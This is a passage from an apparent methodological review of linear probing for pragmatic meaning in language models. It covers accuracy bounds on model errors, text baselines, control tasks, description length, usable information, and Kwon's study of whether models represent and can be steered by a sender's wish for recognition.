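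The formula can give a wrong bound if the two accuracies come from different items. Kwon's probe accuracies cover all 120 messages, but the main behavioural score covers only the 60 whose senders wanted recognition. The model respected that wish in 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the other 21. With the layer-18 probe accuracy of 94%, the formula gives a lower bound of 83% for the probe's accuracy on those 21 messages. But 94% accuracy on 120 messages means about seven mistakes, and all seven could be among the 21, so the probe is guaranteed to be right on only 14 of them, or 67%. This problem doesn't arise at layer 24, where the probe made no mistakes.

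When the probe is only slightly more accurate than the model, the bound is too low to be of much use. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models on factual questions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the probe for GPT-J scored 62.5% and the model 61.8%, which guarantees only that the probe was right on at least 2% of the questions the model got wrong. A coin toss would get about half of them right. The small difference also means that the model was right and the probe wrong on nearly as many questions as the reverse, so it would be wrong to say that the probe got everything right that the model did and more.

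Liu and colleagues also point out that their probes learned from many labelled examples while the models received none. When they trained GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets. A gap between p and m can therefore come partly from the probe's training on the task. The bound also doesn't show where the probe's information came from, since it would be the same for a text baseline with the same accuracy.

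### How a constant answer can score 89% on the errors

An alternative is to test the probe directly on the items that the model gets wrong. This gives the exact share of those items that the probe decodes correctly, but it can be badly misleading on its own.

Suppose a test has 500 sarcastic and 500 sincere remarks, and the model is biased towards answering "sincere". It gives that answer for 400 of the sarcastic remarks and 450 of the sincere ones, so it gets 450 items wrong and 550 right. The table compares a classifier that always outputs "sarcastic" with a probe that is right 80% of the time on every kind of item.

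| Items | Number | Constant classifier right | 80% probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, model answers "sincere" | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Sincere, model answers "sarcastic" | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| **All errors** | **450** | **400 (89%)** | **360 (80%)** |
| Sarcastic, model answers "sarcastic" | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Sincere, model answers "sincere" | 450 | 0 | 360 |
| **All correct answers** | **550** | **100 (18%)** | **440 (80%)** |
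| **All items** | **1,000** | **500 (50%)** | **800 (80%)** |

On the model's errors alone, the constant classifier scores higher than the probe, even though only the probe can tell sarcasm from sincerity. The model's bias means that 89% of its errors are on sarcastic remarks, so always guessing "sarcastic" is right on 89% of them. The proper baseline for the errors is therefore the share of their most common label, even though the full test is evenly balanced. The bound does not favor the constant classifier in this way, because it guarantees nothing for a classifier whose overall accuracy, at 50%, is below the model's 55%. For the probe, whose overall accuracy is 80%, it guarantees that the probe gets at least 56% of the errors right.

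AUROC within the error subset would also identify the constant classifier, which gets 0.5 because it gives every item the same score. But it would not detect a probe that reads the model's upcoming answer and reverses it. When there are only two options, the opposite of a wrong answer is always right, so this probe would have a perfect score on the errors and be wrong on every item that the model answers correctly. Training a probe only on errors risks this result. Training only on correct answers causes the opposite problem, because the label then always matches the model's answer and the probe may learn to predict that answer. It is safer to train and test on both kinds of item.

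Reversing the answer helps much less when there are many options. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recall a word assigned to a name earlier in a long text, with about 50 possible words. The probes were trained and scored on items where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word. In the easiest condition, the probe found the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. When the distance to the assigned word doubled from 256 to 512 tokens, its accuracy fell to 39%. Some words may be the right answer more often than others among these items, so the 2% baseline is approximate. Pragmatic tests usually have two to eight options, so how often each option is correct matters much more.

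### What a report must contain

A paper needs at least a table like the one above, with counts for every combination of true label and model answer. Readers can then calculate the probe's accuracy on the model's errors, on its correct answers and overall, and compare each figure with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in that group. The model and the probe must be scored on the same held-out items, and the text baseline needs the same breakdown.

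When one label dominates, researchers should report a probe's results for each label alongside its overall accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this for a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers. The probe's accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 73.2% for always predicting "wrong answer". It correctly identified 83.0% of the refusals and 91.8% of the wrong answers, which average to a balanced accuracy of 87.4%. Its AUROC was 0.944. *Why2Speak* (2026) prefers AUROC for imbalanced data because it does not depend on the researcher's choice of cut-off between the two labels.

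The report should also give the model's own scores for the options. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why with an example that can be adapted to sarcasm. Suppose that the model's score for "sincere" is always 0, while its score for "sarcastic" is −1 for sarcastic remarks and −2 for sincere ones. The model always answers "sincere", but its score for "sarcastic" separates the two kinds of remark perfectly. A probe that is right on every error would therefore have found nothing that wasn't already in the output scores. In their own experiment, Pythia-1.4B had to recall which of six words went with a name, and it made 272 errors in 400 trials. The probe was right on 225 of those errors, but in 78 of the 225 the model had given the right word a probability of at least one in six.

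Readers also need to know how the researcher chose the prompt, token and layer, and how uncertain the results are. A probe that is correct on 20 of the 25 items that the model gets wrong scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The interval should be wider if many items share a template, because those items are not independent. Villuri and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole types of logical argument instead of single items.

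If a probe fails, researchers should show that it could have detected the information had it been there. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* recommends adding an artificial signal of known strength to the hidden states and checking that the probe finds it. Some of that study's probes failed to train reliably, and it does not treat those failures as evidence that the information was absent.

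## What else could a probe be reading?

A probe learns whatever best separates its training items. If the sarcastic remarks in a test contain more exclamation marks than the sincere ones, a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting exclamation marks, and researchers can't tell this from the accuracy alone. They therefore add controls, each to test a particular rival explanation.

### Telltale words

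A probe may be relying on words that correlate with the label. In a set of indirect requests, for example, "could" and "please" may be far more common than in the other items. The standard control is a text baseline, a classifier trained on the same texts and labels but without the model's hidden states. The simplest is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs and ignores word order. TF-IDF adjusts these counts to give less weight to words that appear in many texts. Another baseline trains the classifier on the output of a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector. Unlike a classifier based on word counts, it can treat "blunt" and "harsh" as similar.

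Baselines that use only the text often do well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), because slurs and stock phrases make them easy to identify. It did less well on sentiment, which the paper attributes to sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad". *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they demand. None of these tasks tests pragmatics. The last column of the table shows the share of the probe's gain over chance that TF-IDF achieves without the model.

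| Task | Chance | TF-IDF | Hidden states | TF-IDF's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emotions (accuracy) | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% | 83% |
| Bloom's six levels (accuracy) | 16.7% | 73% | about 90% | 77% |
| Sentiment (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 70% |

In the emotion study, a probe on the vectors that enter the model's first layer scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF, so the layers above added about nine points. Researchers who compared the probe only with chance would have attributed its whole gain over chance to the layers. Researchers should also try more than one baseline. On Bloom's taxonomy, a sentence encoder scored only 62%, 11 points below TF-IDF. Text classifiers sometimes outperform probes on hidden states. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for steps in written reasoning and found that a text classifier was slightly better at spotting where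 a model splits a problem into parts, because models word that step in stereotyped ways.

Testing on held-out phrasings removes the advantage of recognizing particular words. Kwon's bag-of-words classifier, for instance, fell to 48%, about chance, on phrasings it had not seen. But word counts fail even when the new phrasings are close synonyms of the old ones, so a sentence encoder is a more demanding comparison.

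A harder test uses words that point to the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed whether a user's request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world. One of their 220 deceptive queries says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to look up live inventory, but the query already contains the answer. On these queries, the probes for all four models beat the best text baseline by about 20 to 24 percentage points. A similar test of pragmatic meaning could include gushing remarks that are sincere and flat ones that are sarcastic.

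Some researchers, including Kwon, also argue that if a probe's accuracy rises from layer to layer, the model must be computing the feature, because words would be readable from the start. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It used probes to identify each token from its hidden state and did not find a smooth progression from wording in early layers to meaning in late ones. Hidden states may stay sensitive to wording even in layers where the token itself is harder to decode.

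### Topic, tone and explicit requests

If most of the sarcastic remarks in a test are about work and most of the sincere ones are about parties, a probe can succeed by detecting the topic. Choo and colleagues prevented this in part of their data by writing queries in families. Each family covers one scenario, such as one kind of travel booking, and has one query for each of the eight possible combinations of labels, so the topic doesn't predict the label. They also reserved five of the 25 subject areas in this part of the data for testing.

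Researchers who collect remarks from social media cannot balance topics so neatly, but they can shuffle the labels within each topic. Suppose 80% of the remarks about work are sarcastic and 20% of those about parties. Shuffling within topics keeps these proportions, so a probe that detects only the topic scores about 80% with either the real or the shuffled labels, while a probe that detects sarcasm loses accuracy with the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the same method to control for position. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have exploited position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position lowered AUROC by an average of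 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the probes had detected more than position.

Emotional tone is harder to separate from pragmatic meaning, because the two usually go together. Most sarcasm is critical, and most people who want praise write warmly. To control for tone, the researcher crosses the two features by adding friendly teasing, sincere complaints and sincere compliments, then trains the probe on items with one tone and tests it on items with another. A probe that reads only tone would drop to chance, since every training item has the same tone. Kwon's probe stayed above chance in such a test, though it lost some accuracy.

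An explicit request creates a similar problem. "Be blunt" reveals what the sender wants, but it is also an instruction, so a probe that separates messages containing it from messages without instructions may have learned only to detect an instruction. Kwon addressed this in a variant of the test by putting a request in both kinds of message and varying only what the sender asked for. The preference is still stated, though, so a model can pick it up from the literal words. To test whether the model infers an unstated preference, the researcher has to remove the request.

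### Templates shared by training and test items

A dataset might contain 500 remarks built from 25 templates, with 20 remarks per template and one label for each template. If the researcher assigns 80% of the remarks at random to training, the training set will contain about 16 near-copies from each template. A probe could then score 100% by matching each test remark to its template's label, without learning anything about sarcasm. Holding out whole templates, like holding out phrasings, prevents this.

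Holding out a template removes only the overlap the researcher has noticed. If the same language model wrote all the items, they may share its style across every template. For example, GPT-5-mini wrote the scenario queries in Choo and colleagues' study, and GPT-5 wrote candidates for the deceptive set. Remarks written by people or taken from another source make a stronger final test.

### Learning done by the probe itself

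A probe with thousands of weights can learn a task that the model never represented. The quickest check is to shuffle the labels across all the training items and retrain the probe. In the emotion study, this reduced accuracy on the test items to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. This shows that the evaluation was not leaking labels, but not how much the probe can memorise. Labels shuffled item by item have no pattern that carries over to new items, so even a very powerful probe will fail on the test items.

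Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control that memorisation can solve. They probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in ELMo, an older network that gives each word a vector that depends on its context. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. If "cat" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence, in training and testing alike. The probe could succeed only by learning the arbitrary tag of each word. They defined

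selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

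The control task needs some adjustment for pragmatics, where the label belongs to a whole exchange and exchanges rarely repeat. A researcher could give each template or speaker a random label instead. But if the test holds out whole templates, no probe can learn their random labels, so control accuracy will be at chance however large the probe is. Holding out templates already prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing them, which is what the control task was meant to check.

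High selectivity also does not rule out the other explanations. A probe that only detects the word "please" would do well on real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective even though it detects a word and not the indirect request itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless describes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

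Researchers also dispute what control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it looked like the worst probe in the study, although another test had suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Hidden states encode which word they belong to, and the word determines its random tag, so part of the control accuracy reflects how easily a probe can recover the word.

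### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined a sender who knows the labels and has to transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If both use a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A confident, correct prediction takes almost no bits, and a 50–50 guess takes one bit.

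The receiver doesn't have the trained probe at first, so the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on it and use that to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability under the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

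If 800 remarks, each sarcastic or sincere, are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400, encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then averages 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25 bits per label on the other blocks, they take 60, 80 and 100 bits, for a total of 340. A probe that learns more slowly might average 0.95, 0.8 and 0.25 bits, for a total of 455. Both do equally well on the final block, but the faster one has learned a simpler relation between hidden states and labels. Random labels would take about 800 bits.

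Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which does not use context, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Selectivity was therefore negative, which would suggest that the layer encoded the random tags better. But the description lengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, which shows that the random tags were much harder to learn. Description length also stayed stable across probe sizes and random seeds that changed the ranking by accuracy.

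They also replaced ELMo's trained weights above the lowest layer with random ones. A probe on this randomised network still identified 95.7% of parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained network, but encoding the labels took 294 kilobits instead of 192. Randomly mixing in neighbouring words evidently makes much of the information decodable, so a similarly randomised copy of the model is another useful baseline for pragmatics. However, description length cannot show when a probe relies on a single telltale word, because such a cue is very easy to learn and therefore produces a short code.

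### Is there anything in the hidden states that is not in the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised an objection to the whole enterprise. Mutual information, written I(Y; X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing X cannot increase it. The model computes its hidden states h from the text and nothing else that varies between items, so for any label Y,

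I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; text)

They also argued that two different sentences almost never receive the same vectors, so in principle one could work out the sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain as much information about a property such as sarcasm as the sentence does. If a reader can tell from the text that Barb is being sarcastic, that information is also in the hidden states of any model that preserves the text, even one that learned nothing about sarcasm.

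On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode a feature or the probe has learned the task. A better probe gives a better estimate of the information present, so researchers should use the best one they can find, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They recommended measuring how much information the hidden states add to a simpler representation. For parts of speech, they compared a multilingual version of the language model BERT with fixed word vectors that ignore context. BERT was more informative in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was more informative in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory, so real probes, trained on limited data, evidently fall well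 short of extracting all the information.

That shortfall is the starting point for the reply. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare the situation to an intercepted message in code. The message contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting it adds no information and makes it far more useful. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

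H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(y|x) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. I_V is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but computation can increase I_V if V is limited, for instance to linear classifiers. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes features as making existing information more usable without creating any.

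Four versions of Barb's reply show how this works for sarcasm.

| | "I wouldn't miss it for the world." | "It'll be torture." |
|---|---|---|
| Barb dreads Paul's parties | Sarcastic | Sincere |
| Barb loves Paul's parties | Sincere | Sarcastic |

The text determines the label, so if the four items are equally common, the mutual information is one bit. But each sentence appears with sarcasm exactly half the time. A linear classifier on word counts adds up one weight per word, so it cannot represent a label that depends on the combination of sentences. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for every item, which gives a log loss of one bit, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the model computes a hidden state with an entry that is high when Barb's attitude and her words conflict, a linear probe can separate the labels with that entry alone, and the usable information approaches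 one bit.

Pimentel and colleagues had anticipated this answer. They accepted that a model might make information easier to extract and urged others to define that idea properly. They knew of no attempts to do so, except possibly by Xu and colleagues. The two positions are therefore compatible. A probe cannot show that the hidden states contain information absent from the text, but it can show that the model has done some of the interpretation, compared with what a particular kind of classifier could do with the raw text.

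The choice of classifier then matters a great deal. A bag-of-words baseline will fail on the four replies above, so a probe can beat it there as long as the model combines the two sentences in some way. A large language model fine-tuned on the labels is also a text baseline, because it receives only the text, and it might match any probe. For errors in the answer, a linear probe is a reasonable choice because the readout also ends in a linear step.

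### The probe's head start

A probe can outperform the model partly because it was trained on labelled examples, as in Liu and colleagues' tests on factual questions. Choo and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 labelled queries and gave the models four examples in the prompt. The probes classified 92.5% to 94.8% of the test queries correctly on all three properties, and the models did much worse. The researchers conclude that the models hold information they do not reliably express when tested this way.

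The gap may also come from the labels. Queries were labeled as changing something in the world or not based on their literal verb. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user probably wants to book one, so a model that inferred the user's intention would be marked wrong. The probe could learn this convention from its 1,600 examples, whereas four examples convey much less of it. For one model, the probe reached 99.2% on this property. Pragmatic tests also have conventions, such as whether friendly teasing counts as sarcasm.

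To show that hidden states make a feature more accessible than the text does, a researcher needs to compare the probe with a text baseline that uses the same labels and split, as Choo and colleagues did. The number of labels can change the result considerably. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF's AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.90 with about 5,000 labels to 0.84 with 500.

To support the claim that the model has the right reading but fails to give it, a researcher needs to compare the probe with methods that use the model's output. The simplest is to train a tiny classifier on the model's own scores for the permitted answers, using the probe's training labels. With two answers, this amounts to moving the threshold between "sincere" and "sarcastic". If the classifier does as well as the probe, the model's errors came from an output bias. A researcher can also put many more examples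 in the prompt or fine-tune the model. However, fine-tuning can close the gap even if the model lacked the right reading, because it changes the hidden states and may teach the model that reading. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probes with both prompted and fine-tuned models and found that many combinations of a probe and a baseline did better than either alone, apparently because the hidden states and the baselines supplied partly different information.

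It also helps to check how quickly the probe learns, because a probe that needs only a few examples has less opportunity to learn the task on its own. Description length formalizes this intuition. In the emotion study, accuracy was 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320.

### When the text baseline beats the probe

*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) shows how much these controls can change a conclusion. Sion tested whether a model represents the path it decides not to take, a planning task with no pragmatics. The prompt described a small network of states with two opening moves, A and B, and rewards at the ends. Gemma-4-31B-it chose a move, and a probe on the hidden state just before the answer had to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the path not chosen.

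Sion had to change the target before the study began. The original target was the final state of the rejected path, but in all 300 pilot cases that was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

The test used pairs of networks that differed in the rejected path, and the probe had to be right about both networks to succeed on a pair. Guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B succeeded on 19.5%. Even a probe score of 10% would have been well above chance but far below the baseline.

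The poor result doesn't show that the model lacked the information. In later checks, the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt. It matched hidden states against fixed vectors for the state names, and these vectors were unsuitable. A new probe that used vectors taken from the prompt got 68.8% of pairs right. But only two of the candidates could be the second state on a path, one for each move. A classifier that found the state on the chosen path and then picked the other one got 81.8%, and the new probe might have been doing the same thing.

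Sion then built pairs in which the choice, the candidates and their vectors were identical and only the right answer changed. Any classifier limited to those inputs must give both members of a pair the same answer, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe scored 52.1%, not reliably above 50%, although it passed checks on the chosen path with scores of 88.6% and 75.6%. Sion treats this experiment as exploratory.

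The elimination problem has a close parallel in pragmatics. A probe can usually read the model's upcoming answer from the hidden state just before it, and that answer is evidence about the speaker's meaning. A baseline given only the exchange lacks this evidence, so a probe can beat it by combining the words with the upcoming answer. The text baseline should therefore also receive the model's answer. Sion's results cannot show how such a baseline would do on a model's mistakes, because the main test included only networks where Gemma had chosen the better move.

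## Do models represent what a speaker wants when they respond as if they did not?

People who share something they have made may want praise or criticism, but language models often offer tips in either case. In a July 2026 preprint, the source of the paired birdhouse messages described earlier, Kwon asks whether models fail to represent what the sender wants or represent it and offer tips anyway. Kwon knows of no earlier study that treats a sender's goal as something researchers can both read from a model's hidden states and change there.

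### Probing for the sender's wish

The two messages in each of Kwon's 60 pairs end the same way, but one sender wants recognition and the other wants an evaluation. The probe reached 100% accuracy on wordings it had not been trained on in all six models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. A classifier based on word counts scored at most 48%, about chance. The probe also worked on base versions of the models, which have not been further trained to act as chat assistants.

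Kwon repeated the test with other kinds of message. In one variant, both senders make a request. The one who wants recognition might write, "please just celebrate this with me, I really don't want any notes." In another, neither sender states a preference, and the reader has to infer it. In two further sets, people with a problem want either sympathy or a solution.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Does the sender state it? | Probe | Word counts |
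|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | Yes | 100% | 46–48% |
| Recognition or evaluation, with a request in both messages | Yes | 96–100% | 69% |
| Recognition or evaluation, inferred | No | 87–95% | 65% |
| Venting or solving a problem | Yes | 97–100% | 79% |
| Support or help with a difficulty, inferred | No | 71–86% | 57% |

The perfect scores come from messages that state the preference. When the reader has to infer the preference, the probe's lead over word counts shrinks from more than 50 percentage points to between 14 and 30. These smaller leads are better evidence about pragmatic meaning.

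A sentence encoder would be a harder baseline to beat than word counts on new wordings. Kwon used one to score the models' replies but did not compare the probe with one. The results show that the hidden states carry something more general than particular words, but a sentence encoder might recover the same information from the text. This matters most for the stated preferences, where similarity of meaning might be enough to match a new wording to an old one.

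### What the models replied

Kwon gave each model the 60 messages from senders who wanted recognition and searched the replies for phrases that offer feedback, criticism or help. A reply respected the sender's wish if it only acknowledged the achievement. The last column of the table shows the effect of steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states while the model generates its reply.

| Model | Wish respected by default (95% interval) | With steering |
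|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% (53–77%) | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% (47–72%) | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% (45–68%) | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% (72–92%) | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% (80–95%) | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% (87–98%) | 96% |

Three of the six models offered unwanted feedback in 35% to 43% of their replies. At its best layer, the Qwen2.5-3B probe classified every message correctly, including the 21 that drew unwanted feedback. These three models aren't sharply separated from the other three, which Kwon says already respect the speaker's wish. The intervals for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B overlap, and a seventh model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave unwanted feedback in 22% of its replies, although Kwon counts it among those that don't fail. These intervals probably understate the uncertainty because many messages share a wording.

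Kwon also tested whether the two groups of models differ in how closely the intent direction lines up with the final step that produces the reply's opening words. The results did not meet the criterion Kwon had set in advance. It remains unexplained why some models act on the wish and others don't.

The failure rate depends on how the replies are scored. When Kwon rescored the unsteered replies from four models with a sentence encoder, the results matched the main measure on only 57% to 88% of them. The encoder scored Qwen2.5-7B as respecting the wish 90% of the time, compared with 60% under the main measure. Kwon attributes the difference to replies that sound warm but still contain tips, which the encoder classified by their tone. That is plausible, and Kwon and two volunteers also annotated replies by hand to validate the main measure. But if the encoder's figure were right, Qwen2.5-7B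 would fail only 10% of the time, which would leave little to explain.

### Is unwanted feedback a wrong answer?

A sender who says they are proud of a birdhouse hasn't asked anyone to withhold advice. If a model congratulates them and adds a suggestion, Kwon's measure counts the reply as a failure, though many people would find it friendly. Kwon accepts that a warm reader might rightly offer a gentle note, and says the measure shows whether the intent affects the reply, not that models should always hold back. The messages also contain almost no detail about the birdhouse, so offering to help with it may be a way to continue the conversation.

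A model could give advice because its training rewarded helpful suggestions, even if it understands what the sender wants and could state it correctly when asked. In the CEI benchmark, by contrast, the model has to name an emotion, so its answer is at least a claim about the speaker.

Some of Kwon's other messages leave less doubt about what the sender wants. In the venting set, senders say things like "I'm not looking for advice, I just need to be heard." Qwen2.5-3B still offered a solution in 30% of its replies. Because the sender stated the wish explicitly, the model failed to follow an instruction rather than missing an implied meaning. When senders don't state what they want, the meaning is more clearly pragmatic, but it is harder to call any particular reply wrong.

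The default replies also varied with what the sender wanted. The two smaller Qwen models gave feedback to 77% and 80% of senders who asked for it, compared with 35% and 40% of those who wanted recognition. This pattern could arise if the models use the sender's wish but have a general bias towards giving feedback, so it need not mean that the information is lost before the reply.

### Steering the replies towards recognition

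If the probe's direction affects replies, then moving the hidden states along it should change how often the model gives feedback. Kwon tested this by replacing the hidden state h at the latest token with

h′ = h + c · m · w/|w|

at one layer, throughout the generation of the reply. Here w is the probe's weight vector, pointed towards recognition, |w| is its length, and m is the average length of a hidden state at that layer. With c = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical hidden state, which makes this a strong intervention. On Qwen2.5-3B, the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition rose from 65% to 82% at c = 0.5 and 98% at c = 1. At c = 1.5, the model's text stopped being coherent.

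Kwon chose the layer for most models by trying several on the same messages used for the final score, which tends to inflate the result. For two models, Kwon chose the layer on separate messages, and the share still rose, from 70% to 100% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also rose from 62% to 100% on 23 messages that Kwon wrote without templates, such as "just got back from my first 5k, didn't stop once." However, that sample is small, and Kwon designed both sets of messages.

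Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly in the prompt what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering, raising the share to 93%. A vaguer hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, perhaps because it prompted the model to offer help.

#### Did steering change the intent or just suppress feedback?

Steering towards recognition also reduced feedback that senders had asked for. For messages such as "be blunt", the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% on another, and from 68% to 42% on Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon attributes this to the steered intent overriding the sender's request, but a direction that only suppresses feedback would have the same effect.

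To separate the two explanations, Kwon trained another linear classifier to predict whether a reply contained feedback, regardless of what the sender wanted. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the intent direction, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). This is weak evidence that the two directions have different effects, because two noisy estimates of the same direction can also have a low cosine in a space with thousands of dimensions, and Kwon says the estimate from the replies is noisy. The steering results are more informative, but they fit both explanations.

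Kwon also compared the learned direction with random directions of the same length, steering 24 items both ways and counting how many more replies contained feedback when steered towards evaluation than towards recognition. The difference for the learned direction was 14 on Qwen2.5-3B (17 replies against 3) and 16 on Qwen2.5-7B. The largest differences among 48 random directions were 13 and 15, so the learned direction beat the best of them by only one reply on each model. Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels reached at most 10, though in an earlier run one of them tied with the learned direction on Qwen2.5-7B.

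The result for Qwen2.5-3B also depended on the length of the replies, which these comparisons limited to 45 tokens. When Kwon raised the limit to 100, 17 of the 24 replies steered towards recognition contained feedback, up from 3. The model congratulated the sender and then went on to give advice. The difference between the two steering directions fell to 4, well within the range that random directions produced, so the 98% figure may not hold for replies of ordinary length. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 14 at the longer limit and stayed at 14 when Kwon ignored the first sentence of every reply, so steering had changed more than the opening.

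#### The failed test on support and help

The support-or-help messages are a harder case because the sender never states which one they want. All six models offered solutions somewhat more often to senders who wanted help than to those who wanted support. Mistral-7B offered them to 47% of senders who wanted help and 22% of those who wanted support, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 15% and 10%.

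Steering towards support reduced the number of solutions, but random directions had effects at least as large. On Qwen2.5-3B, the two steering directions differed by 6 replies, while a random direction reached 19. On Phi-3.5-mini, they differed by 11, while a random direction reached 16. Kwon records this as a null result and claims only that the hidden states represent the intent. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes the possibility that a linearly readable variable has no causal connection to the output. The null result doesn't prove that this happened here, since the probe's direction may have been a poor estimate of the one the model uses.

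#### Where in the model steering works

On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 100% at layer 24, but steering there left the share of respected wishes at 67%, about the same as without steering. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 99% at layer 10, and steering began to have a clear effect at layer 14. In both models the probe worked at an earlier layer than steering, which Kwon takes as consistent with a model that encodes the wish and then fails to use it. Kwon acknowledges that this order isn't diagnostic, because features that models do act on often show it too. Switching off single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention operation) in late layers didn't restore the right behaviour, and switching off the best candidate improved only one reply out of 16.

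A direction that separates the two kinds of message perfectly may still not work for steering. As a basic check, steering towards evaluation should produce more feedback than steering towards recognition. The difference between the class means, taken at the layer where the probe did best, failed this check. Only the logistic regression weights from a later layer passed.

Kwon's study is a single-author preprint, and nearly all its messages come from templates that Kwon wrote. It tests open models from 2023 and 2024 and lacks a sentence-encoder baseline. The code, messages and preregistered plans are public, so other researchers can add that baseline and test newer models.

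### Probes for the beliefs of story characters

Earlier researchers looked for a related kind of information, what a character in a story believes. Their work is part of the study of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and reason from them. Belief is distinct from meaning, but listeners often need to know what a speaker believes to work out what the speaker means. For example, Alan can recognise Barb's sarcasm about the party only if he knows what she thinks of Paul's parties.

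*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories from the BigToM test set. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

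In Mistral-7B, many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most heads were at chance for Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Word counts would fail to predict this label, as they do for the four versions of Barb's reply, because the label depends on the combination of what the statement says and whether Noor saw the swap.

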